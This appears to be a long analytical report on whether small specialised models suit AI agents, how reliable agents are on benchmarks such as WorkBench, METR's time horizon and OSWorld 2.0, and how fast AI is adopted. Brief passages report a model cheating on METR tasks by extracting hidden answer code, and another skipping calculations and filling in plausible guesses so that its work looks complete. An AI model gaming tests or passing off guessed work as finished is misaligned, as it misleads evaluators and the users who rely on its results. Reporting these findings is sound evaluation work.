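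Their main reason is that agents use only a small part of what a large model can do. Developers who build an agent on a general model spend much of their effort restricting it with prompts, tool lists and rules. For example, one call in the invoice agent only has to copy a total from a document. Knowing about law and cooking doesn't help with that, so a small model trained for the task should do as well.

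Agents also need strict output formats, because an ordinary program has to read each tool call. A general model has learned many formats and occasionally uses the wrong one, but a developer can train a small model to use a single format. The agent produces the training data, since every run leaves a record of prompts, replies and whether the job succeeded.

Belcak and colleagues cite estimates that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation as serving one with 7 billion. The difference in price to a customer may not be the same. A developer can also retrain a small model overnight and run it on a local computer, so that the data stays on site.

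The evidence offered for the claim about ability is a list of small models that match larger ones. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models at commonsense reasoning and programming while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Some of the comparisons are less impressive than they look. SmolLM2, for instance, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, and large models had improved since then.

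A bigger problem is that a narrow job can still be hard. When the invoice agent finds two invoices for the same month, it can choose between them in a single call with a simple output format, but a wrong choice ruins the result. A small model may lack the knowledge the agent needs, even though Belcak and colleagues are right that an agent leaves most of a large model's knowledge unused.

### How to convert an agent

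Belcak and colleagues propose six steps for moving an existing agent from a large model to small ones.

1. Record the agent's calls to the model, apart from its conversations with people, and store them securely without identifying anyone.
2. Collect roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples, then remove personal and confidential information.
3. Have software group similar calls together. The groups reveal recurring tasks, such as extracting data from a form or summarising one type of document.
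4. Choose a small model for each task by its abilities, licence and hardware needs.
5. Fine-tune each model, which means continuing its training on examples of its own task.
6. Keep retraining the small models as new data arrives, along with the router, the software that decides which model gets each call.

The second step rules out many small businesses. A firm that checks 200 invoices a month, with five model calls for each, records 1,000 examples a month. It would need ten months to reach the lower figure, and longer if the calls involved several different tasks. A large bank might record that many examples in a day.

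Belcak and colleagues also estimated what share of model calls small models could take over in three open-source agents. Their estimates were 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company by having a model play roles such as product manager and engineer; 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and 70% for Cradle, which operates ordinary programs by looking at screenshots and simulating a user's actions. They judged that small models could handle routine code, messages based on templates and familiar sequences of clicks, and left software architecture, long conversations and unexpected errors to large models.

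These numbers are estimates. Belcak and colleagues looked at what each agent uses its model for, but they didn't replace the model and measure what happened. Even if the estimates are right, the calls that stay with the large model include the hardest ones, so a small model that handled 60% of the calls would do less than 60% of the difficult work.

### What routing saves

Suppose a developer moves a share p of an agent's calls to a small model. Let c be the small model's price as a fraction of the large model's, and f the share of the moved calls that the large model has to repeat. If all calls originally cost the same, the new bill as a fraction of the old one is:

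cost = (1 − p) + pc + pf

If a developer moves 60% of calls to a model at one-twentieth of the price, the cost falls to 43% of the original: 40% for the remaining calls and 3% for the moved ones. If the large model has to repeat a tenth of the moved calls, that adds 6 percentage points, bringing the cost to 49%. Even if the small model were free and never failed, the cost would be 40%, so the developer would gain more by moving more calls than by finding a cheaper model.

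Real calls vary in cost. If the 60% are short, simple calls that account for only 30% of spending, the bill falls to 71.5% of its original size, or 74.5% with the repeats. The estimates for MetaGPT and the other agents are therefore a poor guide to savings without data on how long the calls are.

The formula also assumes that the system can identify which calls to repeat. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) outlines a way to do this. A small model answers first, and software checks that the answer is in the required format and that the model's uncertainty is low. If either check fails, a small verifier tries to repair the answer. After a set number of failures, the call goes to a large model.

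They suggest judging such a system by its cost per successful task, but they count a task as successful if the output has the right format and the tool runs without an error. An invoice agent that reports £480 when the right figure is £450 would pass both checks. In their table of savings, small models cut this cost by about four-fifths or more, but the values are "representative" ones for readers to replace with their own measurements, so the table isn't evidence that the method works.

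### Tests of trained small models

Small models can become much better at using tools with the right training. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes such training for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and tests it on two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the model handles customer-service requests for businesses such as shops and phone companies. The other benchmark, part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), tests tool calls over several turns of a conversation.

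| Model | τ²-bench | BFCL, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before the training | 32.5 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-8B after the training | 74.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 58.5 | 43.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 84.3 | 71.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 89.0 | 65.4 |

After the training, the small model beat a model 60 times its size at customer service but lost to it on BFCL. The strongest large models were well ahead on both. None of the large models received the same training, so the table does not separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Comparing a small model that has had this training with large models that have not may be what matters to a buyer who can train only a small model.

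Other tests also found that small models do well on tasks like those they were trained for. Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) reports that a model with four billion parameters beat one with 235 billion on financial tasks after training that focused on tool use. Large general models tended to invent the names of database columns. Snorkel created the benchmarks and helped to train the smaller model, so an independent test would be more convincing. In *TTPA* (2025), models with seven or eight billion parameters matched or beat GPT-4o-mini on parts of ToolBench, a benchmark built on thousands of web services. The result is modest because GPT-4o-mini is itself a cheap model. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) uses a still smaller model, with 350 million parameters, that was both trained and tested on ToolBench material.

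Success with familiar tools might be enough for a business whose tools rarely change, but new tools are harder. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a trained model with four billion parameters succeeded on 83% of shopping tasks with tools absent from its training, compared with 35% to 54% for other small models. The paper concludes that less of the training carries over as models get smaller. Size can't fully explain the gap, though, because one of the other models, Phi-4-mini, has almost as many parameters and had trouble producing tool calls in its own format. Training the models to decline unsafe actions reduced violations, partly because the models did less overall.

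Small models also have trouble when one tool call depends on the result of another. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) tested five open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on such nested calls. None got more than 10.8% exactly right. Special training raised Qwen3-8B to 38.8%, which still leaves most of the calls wrong.

A good agent must also recognise when no tool applies. *AuditKIT* (2026) compared models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and found little difference when a tool call was needed. The larger model declined irrelevant requests more often, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

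One way around these limits is to put a small model in charge of larger ones. *ToolOrchestra* describes a manager with eight billion parameters that decides which tools and models to call. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, slightly above GPT-5's 35.1%, and was about 2.5 times more cost-efficient. Nvidia reports that Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, scores only 3.2% on that exam without tools. So the small manager chooses well where to send the work, but other systems supply most of the ability to answer. Belcak and colleagues suggest, as one option, the reverse arrangement, in which a large model manages and small models carry out its instructions.

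### What a larger model adds

*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared a cheaper OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, with the larger gpt-5.5. Each model made three attempts at each of 40 tasks in areas such as finance, software and office work. The agents received a "skill", a set of written instructions for the type of task, in either its original or a shortened form.

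Using the larger model raised the success rate from 29.2% to 55.8% with one shortened version of the instructions. Of eight planned comparisons, only this one stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. With the original instructions, which worked better, the rate rose from 42.5% to 64.2%. The instructions also helped the smaller model, which succeeded only 26.7% of the time without them. This partly supports Ng's point about workflows, but even with the best instructions, the smaller model succeeded much less often than the larger one.

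The larger model cost 4.6 to 6.5 times as much as the smaller one. With the original instructions, a task cost about 0.6 cents on the smaller model and 4.1 cents on the larger. Dividing by the success rates gives about 1.5 cents per success for the smaller model and 6.3 cents for the larger, so the smaller model is better value if failures are harmless.

Failures usually cost money, however. The larger model costs 3.4 cents more per task and fails 21.7 percentage points less often. Dividing 3.4 cents by 0.217 gives about 16 cents, so the larger model is cheaper overall if finding and fixing a failure costs more than that. At $30 an hour, 16 cents pays for 19 seconds of a person's time, so the smaller model can easily cost more overall when people have to deal with its mistakes.

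The study doesn't directly test Belcak and colleagues' proposal, which would divide the job between models. Xu and Wu gave the whole job to one model or the other. The smaller model also had no special training, and it is a commercial cloud model that might not run on a laptop.

In *Skim*, Wong, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied the division of work in agents that look things up on websites. When they simply put cheaper components into an existing agent, average task success dropped by 60%. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because they changed two things at once. Qwen2.5-14B replaced a leading general model, and a plain download of each page replaced a full web browser, which some pages need to display properly.

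In a separate comparison, the smaller model struggled with full pages. When researchers gave it only the part of a page that contained the answer, it extracted the right information 42.7% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o (45.7%). On full pages, its accuracy fell to 26.1%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. A typical page in the tests had more than 200 links, buttons and other elements, and a wrong click early on could spoil every later step.

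Skim uses this finding to decide when the small model should work alone. It records in advance how each website's addresses and pages are organised. Given a request for the cheapest blue headphones under $100, it can build the address of the right search page directly, remove clutter from the page and have the small model extract the answer. A check that needs little computation then compares the answer with the request and the expected format. If the answer fails, the full agent takes over, starting from the page Skim reached.

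Skim cut the median cost per task by a factor of 1.9 without reducing accuracy. The researchers' handwritten programs for nine tasks had been 18 to 101 times cheaper than the full agent, so most of the potential saving disappeared once the system had to handle a wide range of requests. Skim also handles only tasks that involve reading, so the ordinary agent would still be needed to buy the headphones.

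Small models therefore seem best suited to agents in which software prepares each step. Ng has also published a quick recipe for agents in which a frontier model carries out many steps by itself. Even with a frontier model, such an agent is "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable", he writes in The Batch's *Claude Opus 4.5 Saves Tokens, White House Boosts AI-Powered Science*.

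*AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) seems to offer much stronger evidence for specialisation, but its comparison isn't fair. Its specialised agents succeeded on 67% to 100% of attempts at shopping, travel planning, programming and finding substitutes for out-of-stock products, while every general agent scored 0%. Madiraju and Madiraju don't name the model behind the general agents, and they built rules for each task into the specialised ones, so the results may reflect the rules more than the models. They ran each agent with only three random seeds, and several of their confidence intervals range from 0% to 100%. The travel agent's success rate is also 100% in the abstract but 83.3% in the results table.

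Another of their results suggests that something was wrong with the general agents. The travel agent debugged code successfully in 42% of attempts, a task unrelated to travel, while the general agents again scored zero. A working general language model should be able to fix at least some simple bugs.

### Scaling, server use and upkeep

The most common objection to Belcak and colleagues is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. Scaling studies have repeatedly found that larger models perform better, other things being equal. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (2023) found the same tendency in tool use among models trained on data of similar quantity and quality. Some researchers also think that large models have a "semantic hub" that connects ideas across languages and subjects, and that small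 models have no room for one.

Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling studies keep a model's design the same at every size, although small models may do better with designs of their own. A developer can also fine-tune a small model for the task or give it more time to reason. As for the hub, they argue that agents break problems into pieces so simple that a deep understanding of language adds little.

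Most of these replies don't refute the objection, because a developer can also fine-tune a large model or give it more time. But they make it plausible that a small model can be good enough, which is all many businesses need. The reply about simple pieces holds only if something has already broken the problem up correctly, and in many agents a large model does that. A better reply is that a large model doesn't always outperform a small one trained on better data, such as the small models trained on a New York hospital system's own records.

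A second objection is that a small specialised model may sit idle for much of the day, while a company that runs a popular general model can share each chip among many customers. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured part of this effect on an Nvidia chip running a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The chip used 994 millijoules of energy per token (a piece of text about the length of a short word) with one user and 347 with sixteen, though each of the sixteen waited about three times as long for a token. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for a start-up that is designing a rival chip, but their measurements fit the ordinary economics of sharing equipment. A small model with one user could lose a good part of its advantage over a large model on a busy server.

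Belcak and colleagues answer that newer software is better at spreading work across chips. A related objection is that many cost comparisons leave out equipment and staff, and they reply that the cost of setting up servers is falling. They admit that the economics depend on the case and "the jury is still out".

Whether specialised models save enough to cover their upkeep depends heavily on scale. A firm that spends $1,000 a month on model calls and cuts that by 51% saves $510, which won't pay an engineer to maintain several models for long. A firm that spends $1 million a month would save $510,000 and could hire a team. The small firm would also have to retrain its models to keep up, whereas Ng's teams can switch to a better general model.

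Belcak and colleagues think the case for small models is strong, and that developers keep choosing large ones because of the money already invested in servers for large models, benchmarks that reward general ability, and a lack of publicity for small models. Those explanations may be partly true, but many developers probably also find that one good general model saves them more in labour than it costs in computing.

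### Learning from a larger model

Many small specialist models get their skill through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a large general "teacher" model. In the simplest version, the teacher answers thousands of questions and the student trains on the answers.

A richer version uses the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. Suppose a teacher considers an invoice and gives a 70% probability to "approve", 25% to "query" and 5% to "reject". A student that saw only the final answer would learn that "approve" was right. A student that sees all three numbers also learns that "query" was a reasonable alternative and "reject" was not. Training adjusts the student to reduce a measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

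difference = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for each option, q is the student's, and Σ means adding up the results for all options. If the student starts with 50%, 30% and 20%, the difference is about 0.12. It reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Belcak and colleagues mention distillation as an option in their fifth step, but their whole method depends on something close to it. The large model that already runs the agent produces most of the records from the first step, so a small model trained on them learns to imitate the large one, including any mistakes the developer fails to remove. The developer therefore needs the large model first, even if it later handles only a few of the calls.

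A small model can sometimes outperform the larger model that helped train it on a particular task. *LoopTool* (2025) used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to generate and judge training examples for one with eight billion. The smaller model then scored 74.9% overall on an earlier version of BFCL, beating the larger one. This is possible because developers can choose which examples to keep and focus training on the smaller model's weaknesses.

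Training an agent may not always require a large teacher model. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Learning Needs Nothing More Than a Free 8B Language Model*, trained agents in environments where free models, some with only eight billion parameters, generated the tasks, simulated the users and tools, and evaluated the results. Training this way doesn't require paying for a leading commercial model. But a free small model may itself have been trained on the output of a much larger one, as the small DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

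## How reliably do language-model agents do real work?

An agent's value depends heavily on how often it finishes a job correctly, because somebody has to find and fix its mistakes. Longer jobs are harder to finish correctly.

### Why long tasks are hard

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, never repairs a mistake, and makes errors independently, it completes an n-step task correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it correctly completes a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 200-step task 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it correctly completes the 50-step task 95% of the time.

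Checking can help as much as a better model. Suppose software checks every step, catches a share d of the errors, and has the agent try once more when it catches one. The chance of getting a step right is then:

p + (1 − p) × d × p

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, a check catches nine in ten errors, and the agent retries those steps once, that chance rises to 99.89%. The agent then completes 50 steps correctly 95% of the time. If the check catches only half the errors, the agent does so 78% of the time.

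This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that has misunderstood the instructions will probably misunderstand them again. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so the check has to come before the action. Checks also miss errors that look like correct answers, as when the invoice agent picks the wrong invoice.

### Office tasks in WorkBench

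WorkBench is a simulated office where agents handle email, calendars, customer records, website statistics and a project board. When its developers released it in 2024, the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) used it to test 24 models released between March 2023 and June 2026. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7%.

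Styles and Miller test agents on 690 tasks, giving them 26 tools and up to 20 steps for each task. A task counts as complete if the databases end up in the correct state, however the agent got there. They also record a harmful side effect if the agent does something wrong, such as emailing the wrong person. Harmful side effects fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 to 1.9% for Fable 5.

| Model | Cost per 1,000 tasks | Tasks completed | Harmful side effects |
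|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $355 | 97.7% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $76 | 95.5% | 2.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | $22 | 88.0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | $3 | 70.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | $68 | 69.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $27 | 58.8% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | $7 | 48.6% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | $6 | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $16 | 31.3% | 38.7% |

The small, cheap models did badly. Mistral Small 4 did harm more often than it completed a task, and GPT-5.4-mini scored below the 2024 model GPT-4o. None of them had been trained specifically for these tasks, and such training might have helped.

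Costs ranged from a third of a cent per task to more than 35 cents. Over 1,000 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost $73 more than Qwen3.5 and cause 185 fewer harmful side effects, or about 40 cents for each one avoided. Switching from Gemini to Fable 5 would cost another $279 and avoid only ten more side effects, at about $28 each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether a typical side effect is a misplaced meeting or a confidential file sent to a competitor. These costs are rough upper estimates because they ignore providers' discounts for repeated text.

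The best agents now do much less harm overall because they rarely fail, but when they do fail, they have usually done something wrong rather than nothing. By Styles and Miller's figures, Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks, and about 13 of those failures had harmful side effects. For GPT-4 in 2024, fewer than half the failures were harmful. These figures are inconsistent with Styles and Miller's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

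One request was to book a meeting with Dmitri if he had any overdue tasks. He had two tasks due that day and none overdue, but the model booked the meeting anyway. In other cases, a search tool returned its maximum of five results and the model treated them as the complete list. Neither mistake produces an error message, so a simple check would miss both.

The rise from 43% to 97.7% overstates the progress, because Styles and Miller corrected faults in the benchmark, including tasks whose answer key contradicted the instructions. When they ran GPT-4 on both versions, it scored 49% on the old one and 57% on the corrected one, so the fair comparison is between 57% and 97.7%.

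Newer models may also have seen the answers, because the tasks and answer key have been public since 2024. There is no secret set of tasks to test for memorisation. Styles and Miller therefore treat the improvement as an upper bound on real progress. Exposure can't fully explain the improvement, because some recent models, such as GPT-5.1, still score only about 60%. A real office is also messier than the benchmark's simulated one, which has an inbox of 500 emails.

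### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model itself may finish much faster or slower.

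The usual 50% time horizon is a poor guide to reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's original results for GPT-5, which put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes but its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes. A business that can tolerate one failure in five would have to give GPT-5 tasks less than a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

METR fits a curve that can be written as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

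Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A value of about 0.8 for b fits both of GPT-5's horizons. Extrapolating the same curve would put GPT-5's 90% horizon at about nine minutes. Testing for 99% reliability would be harder still, because a perfect model would fail the test if 2% of the tasks were faulty.

The gap between the two horizons also shows that the pⁿ formula is too simple. If GPT-5 had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, not 25. The real figure is lower because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and GPT-5 could not do some short ones.

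Horizons from different versions of the test aren't comparable. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed.

Even the larger set soon became too easy, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

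Cheating makes the strongest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on just five tasks, chosen mainly to show whether the model could speed up AI research.

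METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at programming. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

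Outside analysts trust the trend more than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled workers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get harder beyond that. Going from a 30-minute horizon to a 5-hour one is therefore a bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30, even though both are tenfold increases.

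### Finishing a job on a computer

METR's original tasks are mostly self-contained, but office work often involves several programs and information that changes along the way. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 such jobs, using simulated versions of email, banking and other services. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

In one job, the agent has to file an expenses claim. It must follow a written guide, match receipts in an email account to bank charges, and find an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should include. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user.

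The jobs average about 27 checkpoints each. An agent gets partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, but completes the job only if it passes them all. An expenses claim with the wrong total might get most of the partial credit and still be useless to the accounts department. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs and had an average partial score of 54.8%.

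The two scores also show that failures cluster in certain jobs. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints independently 54.8% of the time, it would complete fewer than one job in ten million. In practice, the agent completes some jobs and makes little progress on others.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of jobs that take a person under 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. The agents usually failed because they forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work, rather than because they clicked the wrong button. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them, so better checking could help a lot.

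The best agent cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed job. These are launch figures, and companies have released stronger models since. But the same Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an updated version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, so a high score on short tasks is weak evidence that an agent can complete long ones.

### Working with medical data

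*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 75 tasks with real patient data, some of it deliberately altered. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 43 (57%). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each passed 38. Each agent had one attempt per task. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's pass rate is wide, from about 46% to 68%.

The standard for success varies by task. An agent that reads a CT scan has to label every listed abnormality correctly, and one that corrects an X-ray report must leave no clinically significant errors. An agent that builds a model to predict patients' outcomes has to match or beat a conventional statistical model, so passing doesn't mean that its predictions are accurate enough to guide treatment.

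Astra passed all 11 prediction tasks, and every agent passed at least seven. But the best agents passed only three of ten tasks on CT scans and two on MRI scans. A hospital that relied on the 57% average would greatly overestimate how well agents handle either kind of scan.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a longer job by giving agents the same 51 questions about patient records, first divided among five tasks and then combined in one. Claude Opus 5 got 48 right when the questions were divided but only 27 when they were combined. In the combined task, it skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most common answers from the training examples instead. Opus 5.5 got all 51 right both ways, and in the combined task it divided the calculations among four subagents. An agent that fills gaps with plausible guesses is particularly hard to supervise because its work looks complete.

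### Work that clients and employers would accept

In other tests, people who know the job judge the work. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. An agent succeeds if human evaluators decide that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects, but that result is more than a year old and is weak evidence about current models.

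OpenAI's GDPval uses a less demanding standard. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the model succeeds if they judge its work as good or better. The tasks are also more clearly specified than many freelance projects. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. The increase alone doesn't show how often a client could use the work without changes.

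OpenAI also claims a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, which covers 55 professional subfields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). That lead is measured in partial credit. On OSWorld 2.0, the partial-credit score was more than double the completion rate.

A more useful figure for reliability comes from AA-AnalystAgent, a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt would be 91% if every question were equally hard, but 62.5% if it always got the same questions right and the rest wrong. The difference matters for checking because running an agent several times exposes occasional mistakes, where the answers disagree, but not mistakes it makes every time.

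Employers' own tests suggest that benchmarks overstate how well agents do real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of task that agents can handle in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him, estimating that in October its agents completed 35% of the company's research tasks that take people four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Agents are therefore improving, and the gap between benchmarks and practice reflects how much harder real work is.

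### How much the interface matters

An agent can also fail because its software doesn't let it do the job. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave the same models three ways to work with business software: a web browser, a catalogue of ready-made tools that each perform a specific operation, and a terminal, where the agent types commands and writes short programs that send requests directly to the software. They tested the models on 729 tasks, such as ordering equipment or updating records, and counted a task as successful if the requested change was there at the end.

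| Model | Tool catalogue | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 31.9% | 34.8% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.4% | 25.0% | 46.1% |

The top four models in the table scored 35 to 40 percentage points higher with the terminal than with the catalogue. In the terminal, their results differed from each other by at most six points. The two smaller models still trailed them there by 18 to 33 points, so a good interface did not make up for a weaker model.

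The catalogues did badly mainly because they were incomplete. On ServiceNow, a platform for managing companies' internal services, the agent had 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 tasks required something that none of them could do. Even suitable tools often lacked a field that the task needed. Bechard and colleagues then replaced the catalogue with one general tool that could send any request to the platform. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose to 73.5%, slightly above its score in the terminal, so most of the terminal's advantage came from flexible access to the platform.

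The terminal's advantage over the browser was mostly its lower cost. With Opus 4.6, a task cost $3.97 in the browser, $1.22 in the terminal and $0.25 with the general tool. The browser was still better for a few jobs. For example, logging in as another user took two clicks in the browser, but no terminal agent managed to do it.

Agents working in a terminal often recovered from technical errors. One agent ordering an iPad sent badly formatted requests and tried addresses that didn't exist, but the error messages helped it find a way that worked. Such errors were about as common in successful tasks as in failed ones. This fits the evidence from WorkBench and OSWorld 2.0 that the most damaging mistakes are those that produce no error message.

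Bechard and colleagues work for ServiceNow, which benefits if businesses automate work on its platform. They used free, ready-made catalogues without improving them, so a company that built a more complete one would probably see a smaller gap. Most of the tasks were short and involved a single system, so the results may not hold for jobs like those in OSWorld 2.0.

### Better models or better workflows?

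Better general models probably account for most of the improvement since 2024. Styles and Miller ran all 24 models with the same software, and the scores still ranged from 31% to 98%. WorkBench's best score rose by 55 points, and 41 of those points, about three-quarters, remain after replacing GPT-4's original result with its score on the corrected benchmark. Memorised answers may account for some of that rise. HealthAgentBench, which has much newer tasks, also supports this explanation. Claude Opus 5 passed 24 of its tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 43, both running in Claude Code with the same minimal instructions.

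Some of the improvement came from changes to both the model and the workflow. In 2024, WorkBench agents wrote their tool calls as ordinary text, and many failed because the software couldn't read them. Providers have since eliminated this kind of failure by training models to make tool calls, which improved the model, and by forcing the output into the right format, which is part of the workflow.

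Bechard and colleagues' results show that the workflow has a large effect on what any given model achieves. Written instructions also helped the cheaper model in Xu and Wu's study, though the larger one stayed well ahead. So Ng was right that a workflow can matter more than the choice of model, especially if the existing workflow is bad. But a business can add a missing tool only once, and further gains have to come from better checking or a better model. Newer models like Opus 5.5 also increasingly handle tasks that developers used to build into the workflow, such as dividing up a long job.

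## Would agents short of AGI bring most of the economic benefit?

Even a reliable agent brings no economic benefit until people use it, and adoption can take much longer than building the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this delay, more than any shortage of intelligence, will determine how soon AI changes the economy. If they are right, businesses still have a lot to gain from the models they already have, as Ng says. The opposing argument is that agents can do only part of most jobs, and the remaining part limits the gain until AI becomes more general.

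### From invention to reorganisation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. In a World Bank conference talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave an example of each stage and a way to measure it.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of whether users work better | Capable models are often unreliable |
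| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A model that passes the bar exam has completed only the first stage. Lawyers' daily work differs from exam questions, so someone still has to build a product that helps with that work. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust the product, and a firm that bills by the hour may have to change how it charges.

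The last stage is usually the slowest. Many factory owners who adopted electricity early replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else where it was. The larger gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. In their newsletter, now renamed AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control as a modern example. It still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. A more intelligent model wouldn't solve that problem, because the obstacle is institutional.

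Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. An agent can't learn from experience in hospitals until hospitals start using it.

The economist Paul Krugman agrees that electrification is a good precedent, but he gives equal weight to two others. Information technology raised productivity growth in the 1990s and 2000s, but the boom ended disappointingly early. The great boom after the Second World War didn't come from radically new technology. So a long wait for gains from a new technology doesn't guarantee that they will be large.

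### How fast is AI spreading?

People adopted chatbots quickly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that close to 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use in the United States at 62% in May 2026.

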